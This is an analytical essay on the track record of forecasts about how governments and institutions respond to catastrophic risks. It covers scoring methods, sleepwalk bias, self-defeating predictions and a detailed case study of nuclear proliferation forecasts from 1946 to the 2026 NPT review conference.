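# The Track Record of Forecasting Institutional Responses to Catastrophic Risks

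## What it means to forecast a response, and how such forecasts are scored

Governments, international bodies and companies usually respond to a danger once enough people have pointed it out. They pass laws, sign treaties, repair equipment, pay for vaccines or bring substitutes to market. Anyone who estimates how much harm the danger will do is therefore also forecasting, often without saying so, what those institutions will do and how soon. Two people who agree on how dangerous a technology is can still disagree about the risk if one expects a strong response and the other expects hardly any.

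Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence differ widely. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that they differ at least partly because some people assume that companies will invest heavily in safety or that governments will regulate strictly, and others don't. Past dangers offer some evidence about whether such assumptions are right. Five of them left a usable record of what people expected at the time: the spread of nuclear weapons, the thinning of the ozone layer, climate change, the Year 2000 computer problem and COVID-19. That record has to be read carefully, because many of the statements in it were not predictions about what institutions would do.

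### The four parts of a response forecast

An *institutional response* is whatever governments, international bodies and firms do to reduce a danger. Frightened households also change their behaviour, sometimes with large effects, but those changes should be counted separately. A *response forecast* is a dated prediction, stated or implied, about the institutional response. It can be right or wrong about whether institutions act at all (*occurrence*), when they act (*timing*), how strong the action is (*stringency*), and how much harm it prevents (*effect*). Differences in stringency include those between a ban and a voluntary code, or between a complete phase-out and a cut of a fifth.

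A forecast can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another. A forecaster may correctly predict a treaty but date it ten years too late. A strict law that nobody enforces scores high on stringency and close to zero on effect. Timing can matter more than anything else when a danger grows exponentially, as an epidemic does. *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each infected person infects R others, a measure that arrives k rounds of infection late faces an outbreak about R^k times larger. With R at 2, a delay of four rounds means sixteen times as many cases. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that each month of delay would roughly triple peak cases, according to the agency's account, *Ebola in West Africa*.

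A simple identity shows where the response enters an estimate of risk:

risk = P(danger arises) × [1 − P(response in time) × share of harm the response prevents]

Risk means expected harm, as a fraction of the harm the danger would do if no one responded. P(danger arises) is the probability that the hazard is real and would cause that harm if left alone. P(response in time) is the probability that, given a real hazard, institutions act early enough that acting could reduce the harm, so it covers both whether they act and when. The last term, the "share", covers how strict the response is and how well it works. Where the harm is all or nothing, as with human extinction, the share becomes the probability that a timely response works.

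Suppose two people both put P(danger arises) at 50 per cent. One gives a timely response a 20 per cent chance and expects it to prevent half the harm, so she estimates the risk at 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 45 per cent. The other gives a timely response a 90 per cent chance and expects it to prevent 90 per cent of the harm, so he estimates the risk at 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 9.5 per cent. They agree about the technology, but their different forecasts of the response make her risk estimate nearly five times his.

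Because the two response terms multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. If governments are certain to act but their action is expected to prevent only half the harm, half the risk remains. Cutting the risk tenfold requires both terms to be at least 0.9. The identity is also crude. It assigns no value to late responses, though they often do some good, and it treats the size of the danger and the strength of the reaction as independent, though people presumably react more to a danger they can see.

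### Warnings, baselines and predictions

A *conditional warning* is a statement of what will happen if nobody acts. It corresponds to the first term of the identity, with the square bracket set to 1. An *all-things-considered prediction* is the whole product, which includes the forecaster's expectations about the response. The optimist in the example can therefore warn of a 50 per cent risk and predict a 9.5 per cent risk without contradicting himself. If institutions then act and the disaster doesn't happen, his warning remains untested, because it applied only if nobody acted.

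A *baseline scenario* is the modeller's version of a conditional warning. It is a projection that assumes no new policy, and analysts use it as a comparison when they assess policies. Readers often mistake baselines for predictions and count them as failures when outcomes are better than projected. Checking a projection against what its modellers were trying to get right avoids this mistake.

Climate science has a worked example. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, treat such projections as predictions that hold only for a given path of emissions. They took seventeen projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, and compared them with later observations. On a straight comparison of temperatures over time, 10 of the 17 were consistent with what happened. But a projection can miss for two unrelated reasons: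 the modeller had the physics wrong, or people emitted more or less than the modeller supposed. To isolate the physics, Hausfather and his co-authors divided the warming by the change in *forcing*, which is the push that greenhouse gases and other human influences give to the planet's energy balance. They scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 W/m² × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

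On this measure 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

One of the projections that moved from miss to hit was Scenario B from a 1988 paper by the NASA climatologist James Hansen and his colleagues. It projected slightly too much warming, and RealClimate's *Update day 2020* (2020) attributes this to growth in methane and CFCs (the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer) that Hansen's group expected but that did not occur. That is an error about emissions but not necessarily about policy, since emissions also depend on technology, population and economic growth. Emissions may fall below a baseline because of a treaty or because of a recession.

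The further reality departs from a forecast's condition, the less this method can show about whether the forecast was sound. In the same 1988 paper, Hansen's low-emissions Scenario C assumed that forcing would stay roughly constant after 2000. Actual forcing was so different that even the corrected comparison went wrong for Scenario C, although the underlying model was the same as for the other scenarios.

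If an author says how likely a scenario is, the scenario implies a forecast of what people will do and can fairly be scored as one, even if the author calls it a "baseline". Hansen's group, for example, described Scenario B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

### The sleepwalk-bias argument

Stefan Schubert's post *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) argues that forecasters often err in the same direction, by underestimating how far others will go to avoid a bad outcome. Schubert calls this "sleepwalk bias" because these forecasters picture society sleepwalking into disaster. His examples are Marx, who thought the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental collapse and exhausted resources, and the Year 2000 problem.

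Schubert gives two causes. Forecasters tend to extend trends because that is easy, while working out how people will act to change them is hard. People also switch between predictions and warnings without saying so. He adds that they may have a motive for this. Everybody knows that something will be done about a serious danger, so a warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts moves people less than an unconditional prediction of disaster.

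If the bias is real, people who worry about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) may be too pessimistic, because they overlook the enormous effort others will make. Schubert offers this as one consideration among others. He grants that people in the field have thought about the question at length and may have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He also warns against complacency, since optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

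His evidence is a few remembered cases, and readers of the post replied with others. In 1914 the crisis lasted more than a month, and diplomats still failed to stop the war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union before it had defeated Britain, though its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before 2008, traders took risks because they assumed the monetary authorities had tamed the business cycle. Another reader cited climate change as a disaster that had arrived despite the warnings.

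Schubert replied that a list of disasters doesn't refute his claim, because he accepts that sleepwalking happens. Evidence against him would have to show that people at the time expected action and didn't get it. That is a fair demand, and the war and the financial crisis may well meet it, but the commenter who raised them gave no dated forecast for either. The same demand applies to examples that support Schubert. When one reader cited Malthus as a false prophet of famine, another objected that Malthus had given a conditional warning, that food would run out *if* population grew without limit. When someone cited the nuclear war that never came, the reply was that the Soviet Union fell apart to general surprise, which is hardly a case of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. One commenter noted that settling the matter would take a representative sample of predictions, which is hard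 to assemble.

The exchange did improve the argument. In April 2016 Schubert added five conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who matter can't easily observe it.
- It is visible but not salient enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns.
- Conflicts or free-riding stand in the way, as when each country waits for the others to pay.
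- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between situations that meet these conditions and those that don't. If so, they would expect too little action in the easy cases and sometimes too much in the hard ones. This claim is more interesting than the original, and a record of five very different dangers is better suited to testing it.

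### Predictions that defeat themselves

Schubert's second cause rests on an older idea, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. The essay opens with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they believed it would. Merton observed that public predictions about human affairs become part of the situation they describe, unlike predictions about Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. In a footnote he called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. One example is a forecast of disaster that frightens governments into preventing it.

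Some scholars concluded that accurate public forecasts of social events are impossible, as the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued about economic forecasts in 1928. Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises their argument that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it brings about, provided that outcomes vary continuously with the forecast.

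Let *g(p)* be the true probability of a disaster once forecasters have published the figure *p*. Suppose *g(p)* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, so that the risk is 60 per cent if the published figure is zero and falls as that figure rises. If forecasters publish 60 per cent, people react and the true risk drops to 30 per cent, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. If they publish 40 per cent, people react less and the true risk is 0.6 − 0.2, or 40 per cent, which matches the forecast. Such a match always exists when *g* is continuous. The true risk can't be below the published figure at *p* = 0 or above it at *p* = 1, so the two must be equal at some value of *p*.

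Continuity may well fail in policy, though. Suppose a government acts only when the published risk reaches 50 per cent, and its action cuts the true risk from 80 per cent to 10. Any published figure below 50 is then too low, and any figure from 50 upward is too high. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that if forecasters may randomise their forecasts, an efficient procedure can still find ones that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. But the procedure's error shrinks only as repeated cases accumulate, so it suits forecasts of school dropout or heart disease but not forecasts of a danger that arrives only once.

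Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match outcomes in this sense and still be poor ones, and the 60-per-cent example has a related difficulty. The risk is 40 per cent if the forecaster publishes the accurate figure and 30 per cent if she publishes the inaccurate one, so she has a reason to overstate it if she cares more about the disaster than about her record. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists face this dilemma, and that it helps explain why they sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. The essay offers no measurements to support that, but it sensibly recommends publishing the figure for no response alongside the figure for a given response, so that forecasters can be honest without weakening the warning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,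 also recommend conditional questions for AI, because officials can learn little from a bare probability about whether their own actions would change it.

### The preparedness paradox

When prevention works, very little happens, so people conclude there was very little to prevent. Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, called this the preparedness paradox in an interview for NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). Her best example was the Year 2000 problem, which many people remember as an overreaction but she regards as a success.

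Contreras and colleagues explain how the illusion, which they call the prevention paradox, arises in an epidemic. If a disease puts many of its victims in intensive care, a government can protect its hospitals only by keeping infections so rare that most people don't know anyone who is ill. The success of the measures therefore makes them seem excessive to people judging from their own experience.

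Under the risk identity, a small amount of harm can be explained in two ways. A hazard with a 2 per cent chance of being real and no response gives a risk of 2 per cent. So does a hazard that is certainly real, if the response is certain to happen and prevents 98 per cent of the harm. We can't tell which explanation is right from the outcome alone. People who invoke the paradox tend to mention only that it defends successful prevention against the charge that the warning was a false alarm, but the same argument could also be used to defend a warning that really was one.

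A comparison with a place that faced the same hazard but prepared less can show whether the danger was real. Kayyem compares Fukushima and Onagawa, two nuclear plants struck by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, by her account, but its operators had built and trained for a safe failure, and they shut the plant down. The meltdown at Fukushima shows that the danger Onagawa had prepared for was real. For the Year 2000 problem, the equivalent evidence is what happened to computers that nobody repaired.

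### Scoring rules

Three rules follow for the five cases.

**The forecast must predate the response.** Once a treaty exists, people tend to believe they expected it, so only a dated statement counts. This can be a report, a survey, a speech, or a plan that assumes a particular reaction. A warning about what will happen if nobody acts counts only if its author also indicated that nobody was likely to act.

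**The outcome must be observable.** Occurrence and timing are easy to observe because laws and treaties are dated, and stringency is usually clear from the text. Effect is much harder because nobody can observe the harm that an action prevented. Forecasts of effect can be scored only where there is a comparison like the Onagawa one, or a model of the danger that has itself been tested successfully.

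**Scoring separates errors about the danger from errors about the reaction.** The two can cancel. Hausfather and colleagues found that several climate models from the 1970s overestimated how sensitive temperature is to forcing but also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their projections were about right. Perhaps more often, the errors add up, and people blame the whole miss on one of them.

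Ebola shows how easily that happens. In the late summer of 2014, forecasters working from data to the end of August projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, a figure that *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites among several that proved far too high. The whole epidemic ended with 28,610 reported infections and 11,308 deaths, according to Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. A nineteenfold overestimate, followed by a huge international effort, looks like a perfect specimen of sleepwalk bias. The CDC says that its worst-case projections helped to set that effort in motion, and Chowell and colleagues think this likely, which would make the forecasts partly self-defeating as well. (The CDC is hardly a neutral judge of its own influence.)

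Chowell and colleagues found that within districts the disease had spread more slowly than the exponential growth in most models. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, this was already true by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. The researchers attributed the slower spread to infections clustering within families and people changing their behaviour unprompted. Another group's best case assumed greatly increased control efforts and still projected 40,000 cases in a single Liberian county, more than the entire region recorded. The institutional response, meaning what governments and aid agencies did, therefore explains only part of the gap between 550,000 and 28,610, because the way the virus spread and what families did about it also contributed.

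## Nuclear proliferation: predictions of twenty or more nuclear states

The spread of nuclear weapons presents the same difficulty as Ebola, over a longer period. In the early 1960s officials and scholars talked of twenty or more nuclear states, and today there are nine. Treaties, alliances and threats account for some of the difference. The rest comes from governments that could have built a bomb but had little wish to, so nobody needed to stop them. In those cases the forecasters overestimated the danger.

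### The control plans of 1946

Political leaders at first hoped to do more than limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission to put atomic energy under international control. The General Assembly set one up in January 1946, in its first resolution. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson, then US under-secretary of state, and a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, produced a plan. An international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and national governments would keep only the harmless uses. If a country seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would know at once and have time to react.

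In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version at the UN, with punishments that no great power could veto. Under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it wouldn't give up its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

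The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy is limited evidence of overoptimism, because people sometimes propose things they don't expect to get. The general mood is better evidence. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts, found that most writers in the early Cold War thought arms control attainable. It names one exception, a State Department report of March 1946 that doubted any policing system could withstand the rivalry between nations. But that report is the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which rejected policing in favor of international ownership, a far more ambitious remedy, so it was hardly pessimistic about what governments might accept. The hopes of 1946 therefore count as an overestimate of occurrence, though the evidence is weak because it consists of a plan and a general mood, with no dated probabilities.

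### Estimates of the spread, 1957 to 1963

From June 1957, US intelligence agencies regularly assessed which countries might build the bomb next. Their assessments appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers that the agencies agreed on together and the CIA circulated within the government. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) collects papers from the first ten years, with commentary.

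The analysts of 1957 were nearly certain that more countries would get nuclear weapons over the next decade and that effective international control would become increasingly hard to achieve. They were right about the first. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the historian Avner Cohen found that Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967. The second forecast, which concerned the institutional response, held for that decade, but a year later governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of the world still belongs to. The analysts did badly on individual countries. They gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb and thought Sweden was likely to build one, but neither did. They placed China in the lowest tier, more than ten years away and dependent on foreign help, but it tested a bomb seven years later.

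By 1960 they were more careful. They estimated how long several countries would need to develop nuclear weapons (seven or eight years for Sweden, six to eight for West Germany) but thought none of these countries was likely to go ahead unless circumstances changed. They argued that the Europeans would hold back as long as American promises to defend them stayed credible.

Outside government, the National Planning Association, a private research body, published the most systematic study of the period in 1960. Its researchers scored countries on technical and industrial capacity and concluded that twelve could each produce two to four plutonium bombs within five years. France had just tested a nuclear device, and of the other eleven countries, only China and India went on to build one.

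In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, sent the president the secret memorandum behind the most famous proliferation forecast. It considered how nuclear weapons might spread with and without a test ban. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reports that McNamara thought eight new nuclear states might appear within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Many more could follow, because the cost of a bomb might fall to between a half and a fifth of its 1963 level.

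### Kennedy's forecast and its condition

A month later, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban after years of failed talks in Geneva. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) replied that he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970, "unless we are successful, there may be 10 ...", and that by 1975 there might be 15 or 20. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons.

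The outcome was nowhere near those figures, or near two others from the period:

| Forecast | Year it refers to | Nuclear states forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 1973 | 12 (the existing 4 plus 8) | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 1995 | 32 | 8 |

These counts include Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. From 1974 they also include India, which exploded a device that year but took much longer to turn it into a weapon. The 1995 figure leaves out the Soviet warheads then awaiting removal from Ukraine and Belarus. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) lists nine nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. No other country has tested or announced a weapon since.

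Kennedy's sentence is a conditional warning, but people who quote it tend to omit the condition. Gard replaces "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis. Yusuf also leaves the condition out, and he changes 15 to 25 nuclear states in total to 15 to 25 *new* ones. By "successful", Kennedy meant reaching a test ban. He had a reason to make the alternative sound alarming, since any treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, as he reminded the reporters.

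The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 gave him about half of what he wanted. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permitted them underground, which avoided the dispute that had stalled the March talks over whether each side would allow seven inspections or three. The treaty probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 20 nuclear states and 7. An American intelligence committee concluded in 1964 that the cost of testing underground was unlikely to deter anyone. The CIA thought the treaty would be a political and psychological deterrent, but not for China, France or Israel. Its analysts told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in July 1963 that India would sign but would come under strong pressure to build a bomb once China had tested one, particularly after Prime Minister Nehru was gone. This was an excellent forecast, as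 India did sign and its scientists later set off their device underground.

The agencies didn't share the president's fear. In June 1963, three months after he spoke, they wrote that there would be no "widespread proliferation" in the next ten years. Yusuf says that this estimate repeated McNamara's forecast. But according to Lavoy, the analysts repeated only the claim that eight countries besides France had the physical and financial resources for an operational nuclear force. The analysts were not very worried that these countries would use those resources to build one.

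### Six decades of pessimism

Yusuf's survey runs from 1945 to the late 2000s and draws on declassified US intelligence papers and on English-language books and articles, mostly by Americans, with some by British, Australian, Canadian, French, German and Indian experts. It omits Soviet and Chinese forecasts. Yusuf didn't score a sample of forecasts, so we can't tell from it what fraction were wrong. He found no writer who disputed that nuclear weapons would go on spreading, and even the optimists thought only that governments could slow the process. He calculates that if every country forecasters ever considered a top suspect had built the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by the time he wrote.

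Forecasters grew more pessimistic after each of three shocks: China's test in 1964, India's in 1974, and the discovery in 2003 of the black market in nuclear equipment run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In 1962 the British writer Leonard Beaton and John Maddox argued that the right incentives could keep capable countries from building the bomb. They cited India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as countries that had chosen to abstain, though two of the four later built it. Four years later, after the Chinese test, Beaton sketched a world with 32 nuclear states by 1995, but he allowed that arms control might prevent it. In 1966 CIA analysts thought only India was likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. In 1975, the year after India's test, a CIA study listed ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear weapons.

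Yusuf finds that independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies but says little about why. His material suggests two reasons. First, the agencies sometimes assessed how much a country wanted the bomb as well as whether it could make one, but those assessments were secret. McNamara graded motives country by country in his memorandum, while Kennedy gave the public only a total, and Yusuf thinks this heightened outside experts' fears. Second, the experts' own work was not very rigorous. Apart from the National Planning Association's studies, Yusuf found no public work with an explanation of how its numbers were derived. The gap narrowed after China's test, when the agencies became about as pessimistic as everyone else.

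Some forecasts instead underestimated nuclear programmes. In 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Two years later it settled on mid-1953 as the most likely date and mid-1950 as the earliest, and it repeated this estimate in a report issued five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1962 analysts thought China's first test might slip several years beyond 1963. They also expected China to use plutonium, because they thought its uranium programme was years behind, but the bomb it tested in 1964 used highly enriched uranium. In December 1964 the CIA judged that Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons. In 1966 the agencies said South Africa would need substantial outside help to build a bomb, but it later built six on its own. Almost nobody foresaw that India would test again in 1998.

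Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German intelligence files from the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he reported that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. These results can be reconciled with Yusuf's, because Bollfrass was mainly scoring estimates of how far a country's programme had got, while most of the forecasts that Yusuf faults overestimated how many countries would start one.

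### Scoring the estimates one at a time

Nicholas Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, tested the agencies' record more strictly than Yusuf had. He compared close to 200 assessments of particular countries' nuclear intentions, drawn from the estimates of 1957 to 1966, with what each country did.

Under the coding rule in Miller's online appendix, an assessment is correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the period they specified, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it didn't happen. The standard period was ten years. Miller took the outcomes from existing lists of which countries pursued nuclear weapons, so a country can count as a proliferator without ever finishing a bomb. Miller excluded about a fifth of the assessments as impossible to score because the analysts had hedged with "could", "might" or "possibly".

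Close to 80 per cent of the testable assessments were correct. Accuracy rose from 39 per cent in 1957 and 56 per cent in 1958 to 92 per cent in 1960, and was still above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963.

The figures in the appendix also allow a comparison with a very lazy forecaster who says "no" every time. In 1957 and 1958, 32 of the 43 testable assessments predicted proliferation, and 18 of those were wrong. The agencies got 21 of the 43 right, and the lazy forecaster would have got 25. From 1960 to 1966 only 51 of 156 assessments predicted proliferation. This time the agencies got 135 right and the lazy forecaster would have got 100, so the analysts had learned more than simply to say "no". Their remaining errors also changed direction. There were 8 wrong predictions of proliferation and 13 wrong predictions of restraint, which fits Bollfrass's finding about underestimates. (The numbers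 look firmer than they are, since the same few countries came up year after year. West Germany and Japan account for 20 assessments each.)

Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early mistakes. In October 1958 the board that approved the estimates reviewed that year's paper, found the sources on French plans inadequate, and asked for more reporting from embassies and intelligence collectors. After allowing for alliances, type of government and similar factors, Miller found that accuracy later rose by about 70 percentage points for countries the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958 and by about 14 for the others.

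Miller also considers other explanations. Kennedy made proliferation a priority, but he took office after the improvement, and the test-ban treaty came three years too late. America's first spy satellites arrived at about the right time, but they were photographing nuclear sites in countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for Japan and western Europe. The analysts hedged slightly more often in the 1950s, so the later estimates didn't improve by becoming vaguer. Turnover on the supervising board doesn't fit well either. Five of its thirteen members left between 1957 and 1958, but there was no similar change before the larger jump in accuracy in 1960. Miller can't rule out changes among the more junior analysts. To check that the improvement lasted, he scored an estimate from 1974 in the same way and found 89 per cent of its assessments correct.

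Differences in definition and sample help reconcile the two studies. Many of the statements that Yusuf reports as forecasts are lists of countries that *could* produce a weapon within some number of years, which aren't forecasts under Miller's rule. Miller's sample also contains none of the presidents, professors and journalists who gave the most frightening numbers.

### Reading capability as intent

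Yusuf traces many of the exaggerated forecasts to the mistaken assumption that a country able to build the bomb would build it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. He was looking only at countries that had built them. Beaton and Maddox estimate that Canada could have made a bomb by 1957, and it hadn't, so Healey's claim was already false when he made it.

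A forecast of the number of new nuclear states is really a sum over all the candidate countries:

expected new nuclear states = sum of [P(country is able to build) × P(country chooses to build, if able)]

Forecasters who treated capability as intent set the second probability, that a capable country would build a bomb, to 1. They would therefore expect all twelve of the countries that the National Planning Association judged capable to become nuclear powers. Only three eventually built a device, which corresponds to a probability of a quarter. As technology spread, the first probability, that a country could build a bomb, kept rising for more and more countries, so forecasters who ignored the second were bound to predict a steep rise in the number of nuclear states. In 1963 the agencies calculated that a country could set itself up to make two plutonium bombs a year for no more than $180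 million (a little under $1 billion in 2005 dollars), which many governments could afford.

McNamara's memorandum contained the data for a much better forecast. Lavoy reproduces its table, which gives each country's time to a first test and its motivation. Among countries that hadn't yet tested, only China, Israel and West Germany were listed as within ten years of a test and as having "moderate" or higher motivation. Adding them to the four existing nuclear states gives a forecast of seven by 1973, when the actual number was six.

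Motives are a poor guide over long periods, though, because they change. McNamara rated India's motivation as low in his table, noting that it depended on China, and China then tested a nuclear weapon. The table has no entry for South Africa, although South Africa is on his list of eight. Bollfrass adds that a country's own leaders may not know whether they want to build weapons. Forecasters who relied on capability could at least measure it.

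### How much the response achieved

If most countries didn't want the bomb, its slow spread gives us little evidence about how well governments respond to danger. If treaties, promises of protection and threats held them back, forecasters badly underestimated how well governments would respond. We can't observe how many countries would have built the bomb without these measures, but we can make some rough comparisons using the old lists of countries expected to build it.

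Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel did so within his ten years. The list was therefore a good deal better than its reputation. The other four were Sweden and three countries that the United States had promised to defend (Australia, Japan and West Germany). None of the four that built weapons had a comparable American promise. In 1961 the analysts wrote that a Chinese test would greatly strengthen the case for an Indian bomb, and that Japan might build one if China tested or if it lost faith in American protection. China tested in 1964. India, which had no such protection, exploded a device ten years later, while Japan, which still had its guarantee, did not build a bomb.

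Security guarantees don't fully explain which countries built nuclear weapons. Britain and France built them while belonging to NATO. Sweden, which had no guarantee, ran a secret weapons research programme for years but gave it up as public opposition to the bomb grew. Japan had its own reasons to abstain after Hiroshima. Guarantees probably mattered a great deal for West Germany and Japan, and analysts deserve credit for saying so in advance. It is less clear that guarantees count as part of the response to proliferation. The United States made them mainly to deter the Soviet Union and China, and the important ones were in place before anyone was forecasting twenty nuclear states. A forecaster in 1963 could therefore have taken them into account without predicting any new policy.

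The institutional response was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and received a right to civilian nuclear technology.

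The treaty can't have caused restraint that was visible before it existed. Between 1960 and 1966 American analysts made 105 testable predictions of restraint, and 92 proved correct. Their ten-year horizons ran into the 1970s, though, so the treaty may have helped some of the predictions come true. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew before it tested, but this doesn't show that membership stops countries from building the bomb, because countries that want the bomb have an obvious reason not to join. The inspections do seem to have helped governments learn about nuclear programmes, which they must do before they can respond. Bollfrass found that stricter inspections tended to go with better intelligence about a country's programme.

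There is less evidence on sanctions and threats. In 1966 the agencies suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might restrain countries such as India or Israel by cutting off aid, but India and Israel both went on to build the bomb. American pressure worked better on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for their defence and gave up their efforts in the 1970s and 1980s. Pakistan continued its programme after losing American aid over it. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003 after many years of sanctions, but by then Western intelligence had also penetrated the Khan network that supplied it.

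The CIA's 1975 list is a harder test of the institutional response than McNamara's. It named Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons, but several of the others had been seriously interested, so indifference can't explain their restraint as easily as it explains Belgium's or Canada's. The study also contained an unusually explicit forecast of the response. According to the National Security Archive, it saw "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation" and considered the technology already too widely available for safeguards and international regulation to be effective. Governments could at most delay new nuclear states and space them out. This forecast greatly underestimated the effect of the response, and was made when the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for five years.

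Lavoy reports that American analysts reviewed the question in 1985 and concluded that the outlook had improved mainly because the incentives to build a bomb "have not been as strong as once thought". They added that almost every change over the previous decade had increased the drawbacks of a weapon or reduced the expected gains. They were probably right to put weak incentives first for the period as a whole. The forecasts of 1957 to 1963 dealt mainly with rich countries, and they missed mostly because they overestimated the danger. The institutional response explains more of the miss for the developing countries on the 1975 list.

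### Forecasts about the treaty, and its condition in 2026

Experts were predicting the failure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) before it existed. In 1961 the Australian scholar Hedley Bull argued that countries without the bomb were unlikely to accept any arrangement that permanently divided them from countries that had it. The NPT comes close to doing that, and about 190 states joined it. In 1966 American analysts doubted that the superpowers would put non-proliferation ahead of their other aims, but both superpowers signed the treaty two and a half years later. In 1990 two American strategists, Joseph Pilat and Robert Pendley, warned that most developing countries might refuse to renew the treaty in 1995 unless Washington and Moscow made significant cuts to their arsenals. The members extended it indefinitely, but the cuts had begun by then, so this was another conditional warning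 whose condition wasn't met. In 2004 a UN panel wrote that the non-proliferation system might soon erode beyond repair and set off a "cascade of proliferation". North Korea tested a bomb two years later, but no other country has joined the nuclear states since.

By contrast, the analysts of 1966 were too optimistic about inspections. They expected inspections to catch any significant diversion of nuclear material to military use, but India made its 1974 nuclear device with the help of supposedly peaceful facilities.

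The treaty's members meet every few years to review it, and the last three conferences ended without an agreed document. The latest closed in New York on 22 May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the final draft included a sentence that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, which American diplomats insisted on and Iranian diplomats rejected. The Iranians also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue also prevented agreement at the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and argues that these meetings shouldn't focus on such issues. Six months later, the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses,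 according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals had expired in February 2026.

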